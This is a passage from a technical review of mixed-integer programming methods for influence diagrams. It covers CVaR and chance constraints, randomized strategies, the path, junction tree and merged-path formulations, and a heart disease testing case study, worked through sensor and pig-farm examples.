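$$q(u)-(1-\lambda(u))\le\rho(u)\le\lambda(u),\qquad \rho(u)\le\bar\rho(u)\le q(u),\qquad \bar\rho(u)\le\bar\lambda(u)$$

$$\sum_u\bar\rho(u)=\alpha,\qquad \lambda(u),\bar\lambda(u)\in\{0,1\}$$

The first line makes λ(u) equal 1 exactly when u is below η. The second makes λ̄(u) equal 1 when u is at or below η. M is the difference between the highest and lowest utility, 130 in the sensor problem, and ε is half the smallest gap between two utilities, 7.5. The variable ρ̄(u) is the part of q(u) that belongs to the worst share α, and ρ(u) is a helper that sets its lower limit. CVaR is then

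$$\frac1\alpha\sum_u u\,\bar\rho(u)$$

When both operators follow their sensors, the variables take these values, with η = 70:

| Utility u | q(u) | λ(u) | λ̄(u) | ρ̄(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.032 | 1 | 1 | 0.032 |
| −15 | 0.080 | 1 | 1 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0.012 | 1 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 70 | 0.308 | 0 | 1 | 0.076 |
| 85 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.328 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A utility's probability counts in full if both its variables are 1 and not at all if both are 0. The utility with one variable at 1 and the other at 0 makes up the rest of the 0.2. No other η would work, because a lower one would leave the last column short of 0.2, and a higher one would force all 0.308 of the cases worth 70 into it, exceeding 0.2.

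Salo and colleagues also give a direct formula for CVaR. Unlike the constraints, it adds the missing share once for every path that ends exactly at value-at-risk, so it is correct only if there is one such path.

The model can maximize CVaR, require it to reach some minimum, or maximize a weighted average of CVaR and the expected value. Salo and colleagues consider risk measures beyond the reach of dynamic programming. That is true of a single pass through the tree, but CVaR has another standard formula:

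$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_\eta\ E\!\left[\eta-\frac{\max(0,\ \eta-U)}{\alpha}\right]$$

For a fixed η, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected utility with rescaled outcomes. With η = 70 in the sensor problem, every success counts as 70 and the three kinds of failure count as −280, −355 and −430. The best η is always one of the possible utilities, so one can maximize CVaR here by solving six expected-utility problems and keeping the best result. Dynamic programming could solve all six if the operators shared all their information. The integer program needs only one run, which is an advantage when the utility is a sum of many parts and has thousands of possible values. The advantage is greater when the plan must also respect a limit such as the regulator's.

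Penalizing shortfalls also discourages risk. If the decision maker sets a fixed target, the shortfall on each path is a known number, so the average shortfall is linear in the path probabilities. Salo and colleagues also propose measuring shortfalls from the strategy's own expected value. The shortfalls are then variables too, and a linear program would need extra variables and constraints to replace their products with the path probabilities.

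### Finding every reasonable compromise

If the operators do not know how much expected utility they would give up for a lower risk of failure, they can ask for all the non-dominated strategies. A strategy is non-dominated if no other strategy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives can miss the best strategy under a limit, even if many different weights are tried. Suppose each failure carries an extra penalty. If the penalty is below about 103 points, the best strategy is for both operators to follow their sensors, and if it is higher, for both to always fortify. No penalty leads to the strategy in which one operator follows its sensor and the other always fortifies, although this is the best strategy under the regulator's limit.

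Salo and colleagues find the missing strategies by excluding the ones already found:

1. Maximize a weighted sum of the objectives.
2. Add a constraint that excludes the strategy just found.
3. Require any new strategy to be at least as good as each non-dominated one found so far on at least one objective. This takes a pair of binary variables for each objective, which mark whether the new strategy may be better or worse.
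4. Solve again, and stop when no feasible strategy remains.

For the second step, write z′ for the values of the strategy variables in the strategy just found. In simplified form, the constraint is

$$\sum_{z'(s_j\mid s_{I(j)})=1}\bigl[1-z(s_j\mid s_{I(j)})\bigr]\ge 1$$

The left side counts the information states in which the new strategy makes a different choice. Ties can let a dominated strategy through the third step, so each result needs a final check against the others.

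If the weighted sum for the two operators is the expected utility minus 50 times the probability of failure, the first run finds that both should follow their sensors, with a score of 66.4. The second and third runs find the two strategies in which one operator follows the sensor and the other always fortifies, each with a score of 64.0. The fourth finds "always fortify", with a score of 62.5. The fifth has no feasible solution, which proves that the list is complete.

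Salo and colleagues applied the method to the pig farm, with expected income and the average of the worst 20% of cases as the two objectives. Four of the 64 strategies are non-dominated. The amounts below follow from the farm's probability tables:

| Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Expected income (kroner) | Average of worst 20% (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never treat | treat if positive | treat if positive | 727 | 187 |
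| never treat | never treat | treat if positive | 724 | 219 |
| never treat | treat if positive | never treat | 686 | 231 |
| never treat | never treat | never treat | 669 | 300 |

The cautious operators fortify as much as possible, but a cautious breeder never treats, because the worst cases on the farm are pigs that are ill at the sale despite their injections. The breeder then loses both the higher price and the cost of the drug. The second strategy looks like a good compromise, since it gives up 3 kroner on average and gains 32 in the worst fifth of cases. All four strategies leave pigs untreated in the first month, so the breeder can rule out treatment that month without choosing between the objectives.

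The same algorithm can list the strategies that remain when one assumes only that the breeder prefers more money to less. The objectives are then the probabilities of earning at least each possible income. Eleven strategies remain. Seven of them have an expected income above 670 kroner, and none of the seven includes an injection in the first month, so Salo and colleagues suggest that the breeder could drop the first test. They also say that a breeder who wants the best chance of ending with a positive amount should inject every pig in the first month. This seems to be a mistake, because a breeder who never treats the pigs always receives at least 300 kroner.

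Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, list all efficient deterministic policies of a Markov decision process without using binary variables. Their linear program also includes randomized policies, so a deterministic policy isn't efficient if a random mixture of two others can beat it on every objective. By that standard, the strategy in which one operator follows and the other always fortifies would not be efficient.

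### When a coin toss beats every fixed rule

Binary strategy variables force each operator to make the same choice every time a given reading appears. This restriction does not lower the best achievable value if the operators only maximize expected utility. The same is true if they only maximize CVaR, since the CVaR objective is an expected utility for any fixed η.

A constraint changes this. Suppose operator 2 follows the sensor, and operator 1 always fortifies after a high reading and does so with probability r after a low one. The probability of failure is 0.124 − 0.034r and the expected utility is 72.6 − 4.1r. With r = 0.706 the pair exactly meets the regulator's limit of 0.10, and the expected utility is 69.7, which is 1.2 points better than any fixed strategy allows. Other ways of randomizing do slightly better still:

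| Plan with failure probability at most 0.10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| best fixed strategy | 68.5 |
| one operator fortifies after 71% of low readings | 69.7 |
| each operator independently fortifies after 34% of low readings | 69.9 |
| a shared random signal: always fortify 32% of the time, otherwise follow the sensors | 70.1 |

Researchers have studied this effect mainly in Markov decision processes. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages with K constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states. A linear program finds such a policy. This bound does not carry over to the two operators, who face one constraint but, without a shared signal, have a best plan that randomizes in two information states, one for each operator.

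In that field, Dolgov and Durfee's *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* used a mixed-integer program to find the best deterministic policy, where earlier methods could produce only randomized ones. There are good reasons to prefer a deterministic policy. With the shared signal, the probability of failure is 0.10 on average but 0.124 whenever the signal tells the operators to follow their sensors, and a regulator might not accept that.

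Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, ask when randomizing can improve a risk measure itself. If the probabilities are known, randomizing doesn't improve most common measures. The exceptions include measures that combine the mean with deviations from it, such as the shortfall below the expected value that Salo and colleagues propose. In one example, a manager chooses among five projects based on their mean return and semi-variance, the average squared shortfall below the mean. The best single project has a risk score of −0.53, where lower is better. Choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% lowers the score to −0.69, though neither is the best single project. An integer program that must select one project with certainty would not find this strategy.

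Herrala and colleagues state that they consider only deterministic strategies, which let solvers use the on-off condition for products. They do not discuss how much this restriction might worsen the best result under a chance constraint. Simply allowing the strategy variables to take fractional values would not produce randomized strategies, because the linear constraints would then allow strategies that depend on information the operators don't have.

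Soluble diagrams are an exception if the tree is suitable and the cuts of Parmentier and colleagues are added. When the operators share their reports and the limit on failure is 0.12, the best fixed strategy is worth 75.0, but solving the linear program without binary variables gives a randomized strategy worth 75.4.

For other diagrams, one can add the random signal as a chance node. If both operators see a signal with three equally likely states, they can always fortify in one state and follow their sensors in the other two. This gives 70.07 with a failure probability of 0.099. The path model grows from 64 to 192 paths and from 8 to 24 strategy variables. A signal with four equally likely states that only operator 1 sees gives 69.5.

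Operator 1's private signal carries no information about the load, so the usual preparation of a diagram would delete it as irrelevant. Terho and colleagues warn that this step can remove an arrow that matters under a chance constraint or when the objective is CVaR, even though the arrow cannot affect the highest expected utility.

### Getting total utility into one cluster

The path model makes all these constraints easy to write, because every path has its own variable and its own total utility. The junction tree model is much smaller because it doesn't keep track of whole paths. Expected utility doesn't require them, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages and each part of the utility can stay in its own cluster. The missing paths do matter for CVaR, which depends on how often low values of the different parts occur together.

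Under the breeder's best strategy, 28.9% of pigs get an injection in the second month, 30.7% get one in the third, and 30.5% are ill when sold. The small clusters give these three percentages but not the share of pigs to which all three apply. That share would be 2.7% if the events were independent, but it is 4.8% because ill pigs are more likely to test positive and to stay ill.

Herrala and colleagues solve this by merging all the value nodes into one before building the tree. The merged node has arrows from every node that affects any part of the utility, so one cluster must contain all those nodes. On the pig farm, that cluster holds every treatment decision and the pig's final health, and each decision must stay in the tree from the month it is made until the sale. The probabilities in the cluster give q(u), and the CVaR constraints then work as in the path model.

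The price is a larger tree:

| Months until sale | Cluster combinations, separate values | Cluster combinations, merged value | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 | 142 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 122 | 1,262 | 524,288 |

The tree with the merged value roughly doubles in size with each month, so it loses the slow growth that made the model attractive for repeating problems. It is still far smaller than the path model. A node for the running count would slow the growth, as in the problem with ten operators. With 12 treatment decisions, it would reduce the number of combinations in the clusters from 81,902 to 4,554.

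The two-sensor problem needs no change, since its last cluster already determines the utility.

Some limits apply to events rather than utility. For example, limiting the probability that a pig is ever ill requires a cluster that contains the pig's health in all four months. Herrala and colleagues give a second algorithm for such cases, which changes the tree directly. It finds the last of the required nodes and adds each of the others to every cluster on the path to that node's cluster. If two of the required nodes lie on different branches, it first moves one branch below the other.

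In their tests they required the probability of ever being ill to stay below 40%. With the original farm's numbers, the strategy worth 727 kroner breaks this limit, since 53% of pigs are ill at some point. The best strategy that meets it earns only 603 kroner and, oddly, treats pigs that test *negative* in the first two months and all pigs in the third. A pig that is already ill counts against the limit whatever happens next, so only treatments that keep healthy pigs healthy help to meet it. The solver finds the best plan for the constraint as written, so the analyst has to notice that a limit on illness at the time of sale might have been closer to what the farmer wanted.

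Herrala and colleagues compared the solution times of the junction tree model and an improved path model on 50 random problems of each size. On the pig farm problem with two to five breeding periods and CVaR at α = 0.15 as the objective, the junction tree model was always faster, and about a thousand times faster on the larger problems. With the limit on illness, it was about ten times faster. On the monitoring problem, whose structure suits junction trees badly, it was still about a hundred times faster at the larger sizes. It also has far fewer variables on this problem. With six operators, its clusters have 1,014 combinations of states, compared with 16,384 paths in the path model.

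## Stronger path models and a heart disease case study, 2023 to 2025

Hankimaa and colleagues rewrote the path model in a 2023 preprint, and a conference paper followed in 2025. Their version still has one variable for every path, so it grows as fast as the original 2019 model when nodes are added. But it has far fewer constraints, and its linear relaxation gives a bound much closer to the true optimum. It solved most instances of a public health problem on which the 2019 model often ran out of time.

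### Counting paths instead of checking each one

The 2019 model has a constraint for every pair of a path and a strategy variable that applies to it. In the sensor problem, operator 1 fortifies after a high reading on 16 of the 64 paths, so 16 constraints of the form π(s) ≤ z involve the same variable z(fortify | high). None of these paths has a p(s) above 0.288, so the 16 constraints have no effect once z reaches 0.288.

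The first change is to add the path probabilities together before comparing them with z. Write S(a | i) for the set of paths on which a decision maker in information state i chooses alternative a. Then

$$\sum_{s\in S(a\mid i)}\pi(s)\le z(a\mid i)$$

This one constraint replaces 16, and it holds for every real strategy because the probabilities of different courses of events can't add up to more than 1.

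The next step replaces π(s) by p(s)x(s). The new variable x(s) equals 1 if the strategy agrees with the path at every decision, and 0 otherwise. Like π(s), it can be modeled as a continuous variable between 0 and 1. The substitution made the solver considerably faster, although Hankimaa and colleagues see no obvious theoretical reason for it to help. A likely explanation is that many path probabilities in a large problem are close to the solver's rounding tolerance, while x(s) always ranges from 0 to 1.

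With x(s), the constraint counts paths instead of adding probabilities. The obvious version for the sensor problem is that the 16 values of x(s) add up to at most 16z. This can be tightened, because operator 2 also follows a rule. For each combination of load, second report and outcome, the 16 paths include one on which operator 2 fortifies and one on which operator 2 does nothing. Operator 2's rule agrees with only one of the two, so at most 8 of the 16 paths can be active. In general, for decision j, the limit is

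$$\Gamma(a\mid i)=\frac{|S(a\mid i)|}{\prod_{k} |S_k|}$$

The product runs over every decision k that is neither j nor in j's information set, and |Sₖ| is the number of alternatives at decision k. The product omits decisions in the information set because the information state already fixes them. In the shared-report problem, for example, operator 2 sees both reports and operator 1's action, so each combination of operator 2's information state and action matches only four paths, and all four can be active.

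The last change concerns impossible paths. The 2019 model could already drop paths with zero probability. Hankimaa and colleagues also let the modeler forbid combinations that make no sense, such as expanding a factory that the company never built. This can leave fewer paths in a group than the formula for Γ allows, so they use the smaller number as the limit. In the sensor problem, 12 of the 16 paths are possible, so the limit stays at 8. The true maximum is 6, so this limit is valid but higher than necessary.

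The complete program is

$$\max\ \sum_{s} p(s)\,U(s)\,x(s)$$

$$\sum_{a} z(a\mid i)=1\quad\text{for every decision and information state } i$$

$$\sum_{s\in S(a\mid i)}x(s)\le\Gamma(a\mid i)\,z(a\mid i)\quad\text{for every decision, information state and alternative}$$

$$\sum_{s}p(s)\,x(s)=1,\qquad 0\le x(s)\le 1,\qquad z(a\mid i)\in\{0,1\}$$

The equation in the last line is the probability cut, which is now part of the model from the start. Not counting limits on single variables, the sensor problem goes from 196 constraints to 13. A pig farm problem with five treatment decisions goes from 393,226 to 31, but it still has 65,536 path variables.

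### Where the tighter bound comes from

The new relaxation of the sensor problem has the value 95.5, the same as the old relaxation with the probability cut. The limits Γ allow the equivalent of 16 active paths in total. The relaxed solution uses only the eight paths on which nobody fortifies and the structure stands, plus most of a ninth path, so it stays well within the limits.

Larger problems look very different. Hankimaa and colleagues generated 50 random pig farm problems with five treatment decisions and divided the value of each relaxation by the true optimum:

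| Model | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model | 15.4 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| New model | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.81 |

The figures for the 2019 model exclude the probability cut, which the solver adds later. Without the cut, the relaxation can count all 32 combinations of the five treatment decisions at once, so its value comes close to 32 times the optimum in some problems. The sensor problem has only four combinations of actions, so its relaxation has much less excess to remove.

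The cut's share of the improvement can be checked on a problem with five treatment decisions and Lauritzen and Nilsson's original probabilities and prices. There, adding the cut lowers the relaxation's value from 24.7 to 1.37 times the optimum, and adding the limits on the number of active paths lowers it no further. So the published drop from 26.4 to 1.21 probably comes mostly from including the cut in the model from the start, and the main benefit of the new constraints may be that there are so few of them.

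The limits do tighten the relaxation when the cut is missing. Terho and colleagues state the improved model without the cut, a form that is valid when all utilities are positive. In the sensor problem, with 30 added to every utility and subtracted afterwards, the limits lower the bound from 345 to 273. That is still nearly three times the highest utility in the problem, and Terho and colleagues call the model's relaxation weak.

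This also helps explain why the solver became slower when Hankimaa and colleagues made the cut lazy in the new model, which seems to contradict the earlier experiments. Salo and colleagues had made their solver up to about 30 times faster by adding the cut as a lazy constraint, only once a solution violated it. But they compared the lazy cut with no cut at all, while Hankimaa and colleagues compared it with a cut that is always present. Until a lazy cut is added, the solver has to work with the much looser bounds.

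Solution times for the new model still rise steeply with the number of decisions, but less steeply than for the old one. They are similar for the pig farm and the monitoring problem with many sensors, even though the monitoring problem has a much larger treewidth. This is expected, because the model's size depends on the number of paths and not on the arrows between the nodes.

### A good starting strategy saves little time

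Branch and bound can discard more parts of a problem if it starts with a good solution. Hankimaa and colleagues therefore tried giving the solver a starting strategy from a version of single policy update. Their version begins with a strategy that fixes one randomly chosen alternative for each information state, instead of giving all alternatives the same probability.

They tested it on 50 random pig farm problems with six treatment decisions. It found its final strategy within eight seconds every time, and that strategy was optimal in 49 of the 50 problems, although optimality was not guaranteed because this version of the pig farm is not soluble. Yet starting the solver from these strategies had a negligible effect on its solution time.

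The solver must find the best strategy and prove that no other is better. Since a simple search finds the best strategy in seconds, most of the solver's time must go into the proof. Having the best strategy early doesn't shorten the proof if the bounds are loose. In the sensor problem, basic branch and bound has to solve all 31 linear programs whether it gets the strategy worth 72.6 at the beginning or at the end. Hankimaa and colleagues conclude that a tighter relaxation reduces solution times much more than a better starting strategy does.

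The method doesn't always succeed as it did on the pig farm. In the sensor problem, if it reconsiders operator 1's choices first, it reaches 72.6 only when operator 2's random starting rule includes fortifying after a high reading. This is true of 8 of the 16 possible starts. From the other eight, the method stops at 70.

A starting strategy is still useful for problems that the solver can't finish. The method can quickly supply a solution that the solver would otherwise take very long to reach, according to *Path-based model*, part of the documentation for DecisionProgramming.jl, the software described below.

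### Whom to test for heart disease risk

The largest application in the 2023 preprint is about statins, which lower the risk of coronary heart disease. Treating everyone would be wasteful, because most people would not have a heart attack or similar event in the next ten years even without statins. A common rule is to treat only people whose ten-year risk is above 20%, but Hankimaa (2021) points out in *Optimising the use of genetic testing in prevention of CHD* that most events happen to people below that level. Better tests could show which of these people need treatment.

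Hynninen, Linna and Vilkkumaa had already studied the problem with dynamic programming in *Value of genetic testing in the prevention of coronary heart disease events* (2019). In their model, every patient has a known prior risk, based on facts such as age and sex. A traditional test costs €173 and combines cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, family history and similar factors. A genetic test costs €200 and combines 49,310 genetic variants. The doctor can order either test, both or neither, and then decides whether to prescribe statins.

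The objective is net monetary benefit, which values each year of life in full health at €50,000 and subtracts the costs of health care. Over ten years, the averages per patient before the cost of any tests are:

| | Statins | No statins |
|---|---|---|
| heart disease event | €345,093 | €332,949 |
| no event | €382,516 | €385,296 |

Statins are worth €12,144 to a patient who would have an event without them, and cost €2,780 in money and side effects for a patient who would not. Without further tests, treatment is therefore worthwhile if the risk of an event is above 2,780/(2,780 + 12,144), or 18.6%.

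A test is useful only if its result could change the treatment decision. A perfect test would be worth €2,262 to a patient exactly at the treatment threshold, where the decision is closest. For a patient with a 1% risk, it would be worth €121, less than the traditional test costs. The real tests are far from perfect, so they are worth their cost over a narrower range of risks.

After a test, Bayes' rule gives the new risk. Suppose a patient has a prior risk of 12% and gets a result that is twice as common among people who go on to have an event. The new risk is

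$$\frac{2\times0.12}{2\times0.12+1\times0.88}=0.214$$

Hynninen and colleagues estimated how common each test result is from Finnish health surveys of 17,457 people, 919 of whom had an event within ten years. They assumed that the two tests are independent given the patient's future health. The data support this, since no traditional risk factor had a correlation above 0.09 with the genetic score.

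They rounded risks to whole percentages, from 0% to 100%, and compared six kinds of strategy. For each one they optimized which patients to test and treat, then averaged the results over a population of 100,000 Finns aged 45 or more:

| Strategy | Net monetary benefit per patient |
|---|---|
| treat nobody | €379,159 |
| treat according to prior risk, without tests | €379,613 |
| genetic test only | €379,625 |
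| genetic test, then possibly the traditional one | €379,733 |
| traditional test only | €379,784 |
| traditional test, then possibly the genetic one | **€379,786** |

Under the best strategy, patients with a prior risk between 10% and 59% take the traditional test. Those whose updated risk is between 17% and 22% then take the genetic test. About 34% of the population take the first test, 3% take the second, and 16% receive statins.

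This strategy is worth €627 more per patient than treating nobody and €173 more than relying on prior risk. Almost all of the gain from testing comes from the traditional test. The genetic test adds only about €2 per patient to the net benefit, although it stays in the best strategy as long as it costs less than €450. It matters more to the 2,910 people who take it, whose risk is close to the treatment threshold.

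### The same problem as an influence diagram

Hankimaa and colleagues drew one diagram that contains all six strategies, so that the solver could choose which tests to use and in what order. It has seven chance and decision nodes:

| Node | States | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Prior risk, R0 | 0% to 100% | none |
| Health, H | event, no event | R0 |
| First test, T1 | traditional, genetic, none | R0 |
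| Updated risk, R1 | 0% to 100% | R0, H, T1 |
| Second test, T2 | traditional, genetic, none | R1 |
| Final risk, R2 | 0% to 100% | R1, H, T2 |
| Treatment, TD | statins, no statins | R2 |

One value node subtracts the cost of the tests, and another gives the value of the patient's health and treatment.

The three risk nodes have 101 states each, so the diagram has 37,090,836 paths. No patient may take the same test twice, and a patient who skips testing at the first stage may not take a test at the second, because a single test gives the same information at either stage. These rules leave five of the nine pairs of test decisions and 20,606,020 paths, which is still too many. Hankimaa had found the whole model intractable in her earlier thesis work.

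The solution was to split the problem into 101 smaller ones, one for each prior risk. This works because the doctor knows the prior risk before making any decision, and nothing that happens to one patient affects another. If "no test" leaves the risk unchanged, each smaller problem has at most 82,420 possible paths. The population average is the mean of the 101 optimal values, weighted by the number of people at each risk level.

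Splitting also changes what the doctor remembers. In the undivided diagram, the second test decision depends only on the updated risk, so two patients at 20% must get the same decision about a second test even if only one has already taken a test. In the split version, the prior risk is fixed throughout each problem, so the doctor in effect remembers it, along with the first test. This difference doesn't affect the strategy that Hynninen and colleagues found, because everyone with a prior risk of 17% to 22% takes the traditional test first.

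The 2019 path model failed to find the optimum within two hours for 31 of the 101 smaller problems. The new model solved 98 of the 101 in less than ten minutes each.

The solver's strategy uses the traditional test first, then the genetic test for some patients, as Hynninen and colleagues' strategy did. The two strategies also begin testing and treatment at nearly the same risk levels. Hankimaa and colleagues attribute the small differences to rounding. For example, an updated risk of 21.4% is rounded to a whole number before the second test, and the next calculation uses the rounded figure. They chose equal steps because these require no knowledge of how risk is distributed, but they suggest that finer steps where most patients' risks lie, and coarser steps elsewhere, might work better.

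Hankimaa and colleagues argue that their result gives the earlier study a guarantee of optimality that it could otherwise have got only by testing every possible strategy. This seems too strong, because the study could have got the same guarantee by comparing, at each of the 101 prior risks, the last two strategies in which both tests are available. For a patient with a given prior risk, every permitted plan starts with the traditional test, starts with the genetic test or uses no test, and those two strategies cover all of these plans.

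Dynamic programming would also have taken much less computation. The current risk contains everything the doctor knows about the patient's future health, so the only other thing to track is which test the patient has taken. One would choose the treatment for each of the 101 final risks, then the second test for each updated risk after either first test, and then the first test for each prior risk. That makes 404 comparisons, while the new model needed up to ten minutes for most individual prior risks. The study is good evidence that the new model can solve problems that the old one could not, and that an analyst need not list the strategies in advance, but it is weaker evidence for using integer programming on this problem.

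A shared limit would make a better case for it. If the health service could pay for only 1,000 genetic tests, for example, testing one patient would leave fewer tests for others. But the limit would also connect the 101 smaller problems, so the solver would again have to handle something close to the full model.

### DecisionProgramming.jl

The researchers at Aalto University in Finland who developed the path model also offer DecisionProgramming.jl, a free package for the programming language Julia that turns an influence diagram into a mixed-integer program. Jaan Tollander de Balsch wrote the first version in 2020. According to the presentation slides *DecisionProgramming.jl*, Helmi Hankimaa made the package easier to use in 2021 and switched it to Juho Andelmin's tighter formulation. So the main ideas of the 2023 preprint were already in use two years earlier.

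The user designs the diagram without help from the package. For each chance or decision node, the user enters a name, the information set and the list of states. The slides describe the pig farm's whole diagram in about ten lines of code, using a loop to repeat the nodes for each month. The package then orders the nodes. The user fills in the probability and utility tables, chooses an objective such as expected utility or conditional value-at-risk, and calls a solver. The output includes the best strategy and the probability of each possible utility.

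Filling in the tables can be the hardest part. In the heart disease problem, the table for the updated risk alone has 61,206 entries, so the user has to write a function that calculates them with Bayes' rule.

DecisionProgramming.jl's *CHD preventative care allocation* considers a patient with a prior risk of 12%. It uses invented test data because the researchers are not allowed to share the real data. Under the best plan, the patient takes the traditional test first. Patients whose updated risk is between 16% and 23% then take the genetic test, and everyone with a final risk of at least 18% gets statins. Based on the printed results, about 8.6% of such patients take both tests and 18.4% get statins. The plan is worth about €431 more per patient than no tests and no treatment.

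The example also shows how much a user may need to know about the solver. The path probabilities are so small that the code multiplies them by 10,000. The code also leaves out the probability cut, which is safe because all the payoffs are positive. A strategy that repeats a test would follow forbidden paths, which the model has deleted, and would lose their payoffs. The solver therefore avoids such a strategy without an extra constraint.

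The documentation's examples use the commercial solver Gurobi, but the package doesn't depend on it. The package extends JuMP, a Julia package that gives many solvers a common interface, as JuliaCon's *Making hard decisions* (2023) explains. When the user DomDF asked about alternatives in *Influence Diagrams Solvers*, someone recommended the free, open-source solver HiGHS.

Older programs for influence diagrams are more limited in the strategies they can find. Terho and colleagues note that GeNIe assumes perfect recall and by default calculates the expected utility of every strategy. Hugin uses single policy update by default, so it may stop at a local maximum when the decision makers don't share all their information.

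Version 2.0.0 of DecisionProgramming.jl added a new formulation, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of DecisionProgramming*. The package's documentation now recommends this formulation, the junction tree model, over the path model because it is generally faster.

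## Merging paths that the decision makers cannot tell apart, 2026

The path model gives each path its own variable, even when two paths differ only in things that no decision maker sees. In the sensor problem, neither operator sees the load, and nobody knows whether the structure will fail until both have acted. In a January 2026 paper, revised that November, Terho and colleagues proposed an integer program with one variable for each group of paths that look alike to the decision makers. They call it Reformulated Decision Programming, though "merged-path model" describes it better.

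The paper that introduced the path model had already suggested combining variables in a similar way. Salo, Oliveira and colleagues announced "new and more efficient reformulations" in *Solving influence diagrams with MILPs*, presented at a conference in July 2025, but gave no details.

### Which paths can share a variable

The model starts from the observation set O, which contains every decision node and every chance node with an arrow into at least one decision. In the sensor problem, O is {R1, R2, A1, A2}, which leaves out the load and the failure.

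Two paths with the same states on O are always active together, for the following reasons:

1. A path is active if, at every decision, the strategy picks the path's alternative in the path's information state.
2. Checking this takes only the states of the decisions and of the nodes that decision makers observe. All of these nodes are in O.
3. Two paths that agree on O therefore pass or fail exactly the same checks.

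One variable y(o) can then replace the separate variables x(s) of all the paths that share the combination o. Its coefficient in the objective is the sum of their contributions:

$$W(o)=\sum_{s:\ s_O=o} p(s)\,U(s)$$

Both sensors read high and both operators fortify on four paths. If the load is high and the structure stands, the path contributes 0.288 × 70 = 20.16. If the load is high and the structure fails, it contributes 0.032 × (−30) = −0.96. If the load is low and the structure stands, it contributes 0.02 × 70 = 1.4. The fourth path contributes nothing because the structure cannot fail under a low load. The merged variable's coefficient is the sum of these contributions, 20.6.

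All the coefficients for the sensor problem fit in a small table. The middle column stands for two variables in each row, one for each operator, so there are 16 in total:

| Reports | Neither fortifies | Only one fortifies | Both fortify |
|---|---|---|---|
| both high | 14.8 | 12.9 | **20.6** |
| only sensor 1 high | **11.2** | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| only sensor 2 high | **11.2** | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| both low | **32.8** | 27.9 | 23.6 |

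A strategy selects one entry from each row. If both operators follow their sensors, the entries are 20.6, 9.6, 9.6 and 32.8, which add up to 72.6, as before.

### The program and its extra inequality

Write C_I for the chance nodes in O, and S_O(a | i) for the combinations in which a decision maker in information state i chooses alternative a. The program is

$$\max\ \sum_{o} W(o)\,y(o)$$

$$\sum_{a} z(a\mid i)=1\quad\text{for every decision and information state } i$$

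$$\sum_{o\in S_O(a\mid i)}y(o)\le\Gamma(a\mid i)\,z(a\mid i)\quad\text{for every decision, information state and alternative}$$

$$\sum_{o:\ o_{C_I}=c}y(o)\le 1\quad\text{for every combination } c \text{ of observed events}$$

$$0\le y(o)\le 1,\qquad z(a\mid i)\in\{0,1\}$$

Apart from the merging, the first three lines are the same as in the improved path model, and Terho and colleagues keep its limits Γ. The fourth line is new and allows at most one combination of actions to be active once the observed events are fixed.

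To see why, we can fix all the observed events and follow the strategy from the first decision onwards. That decision can depend only on observed events, so its rule picks a single alternative. A later decision may also depend on earlier actions, but those are already settled, so its rule picks a single alternative too. The argument doesn't require perfect recall, because each rule uses only its own information state. It does require an acyclic graph, since otherwise there might be no first decision.

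As in the path model, the variables y can be continuous because a maximizing solver raises y to 1 when the strategy permits a combination with a positive coefficient. Terho and colleagues assume that every utility is positive, which one can arrange by adding a constant, but it is enough for the merged coefficients to be positive. All 16 are positive in the sensor problem, so the program gives the right answer without the added 30, even though some failures have negative utilities.

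The whole program for two sensors has eight binary variables, 16 continuous ones and 16 constraints. The path model has 64 continuous variables.

### Where the bound of 75.8 comes from

In the linear relaxation, the solver can choose the largest entry in each row of the table, shown in bold. These entries sum to 75.8, which is also the value of the problem in which the operators share their reports. To choose them, operator 1 would have to respond to a high reading by fortifying when sensor 2 also reads high and doing nothing when sensor 2 reads low. This is possible in the relaxation because operator 1's two strategy variables for a high reading can each equal 0.5.

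Without the extra inequality, the solver could set every strategy variable to 0.5 and every y to 1, which would count all 16 entries at once and give a bound of 255.

Merging accounts for only part of the improvement. By the same argument, even without merging, at most one combination of actions can be active once every chance event is fixed. Adding this rule to the improved path model, without the probability cut, lowers its bound from 273 to 89. The relaxation then behaves as if the operators knew the load and whether the structure would fail. Merging removes that foresight by combining an action's good and bad outcomes in a single variable, which lowers the bound to 75.8.

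On the merged-path model, basic branch and bound solves nine linear programs if it first branches on the choices that follow high readings, compared with 31 for the path model and five for the junction tree model with cuts. The merged-path programs are smaller than the junction tree ones, with 16 continuous variables instead of 54.

### When a decision changes what people observe

In the sensor problem, the actions do not affect the readings. The bound can be much worse when they do. Suppose an oil well is wet with probability 0.4. Drilling costs 70, and a wet well pays 200. A test costs 10 and is right with probability 0.8. Drilling without a test is worth 10 on average. The best plan is to order the test and drill only after a "wet" result, which is worth 23.2 on average.

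The worst outcome is −80, for a test followed by a dry well, so the modeler adds 80 to every utility. The test report has three states, "wet", "dry" and "not available", and the extra inequality applies to each separately. The relaxation can therefore combine the no-test plan in the state "not available" with the test plan in the other two. The probabilities then add up to 2, and the bound is 90 + 103.2 − 80 = 113.2, although even perfect information about the well would be worth only 52.

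Changing the extra inequality to an equation reduces the damage. The equation holds for every real strategy because exactly one combination of actions fits each combination of observed events. It also forces the solver to count unfavorable outcomes, so the added constant is unnecessary and the relaxation cannot count it twice. The bound is then 38.8. The modeler must keep variables for impossible combinations, such as a "wet" result without a test, because otherwise some equations might have no solution.

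Terho and colleagues use the equations when the objective is conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst share of cases. With inequalities, the solver could set y to 0 for combinations with poor outcomes and make the worst cases look better than they are. Calculating this objective requires the probability of each total utility, so every merged variable has a short list of probabilities as well as an expected value. For two high readings and two fortifications, the list has a probability of 0.032 for a utility of −30 and 0.308 for a utility of 70.

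The equations are also a sensible precaution with chance constraints. Without them, for example, the solver could choose a plan that sometimes exceeds a strict budget. It would set y to 0 for the overspending combinations and lose only their utility.

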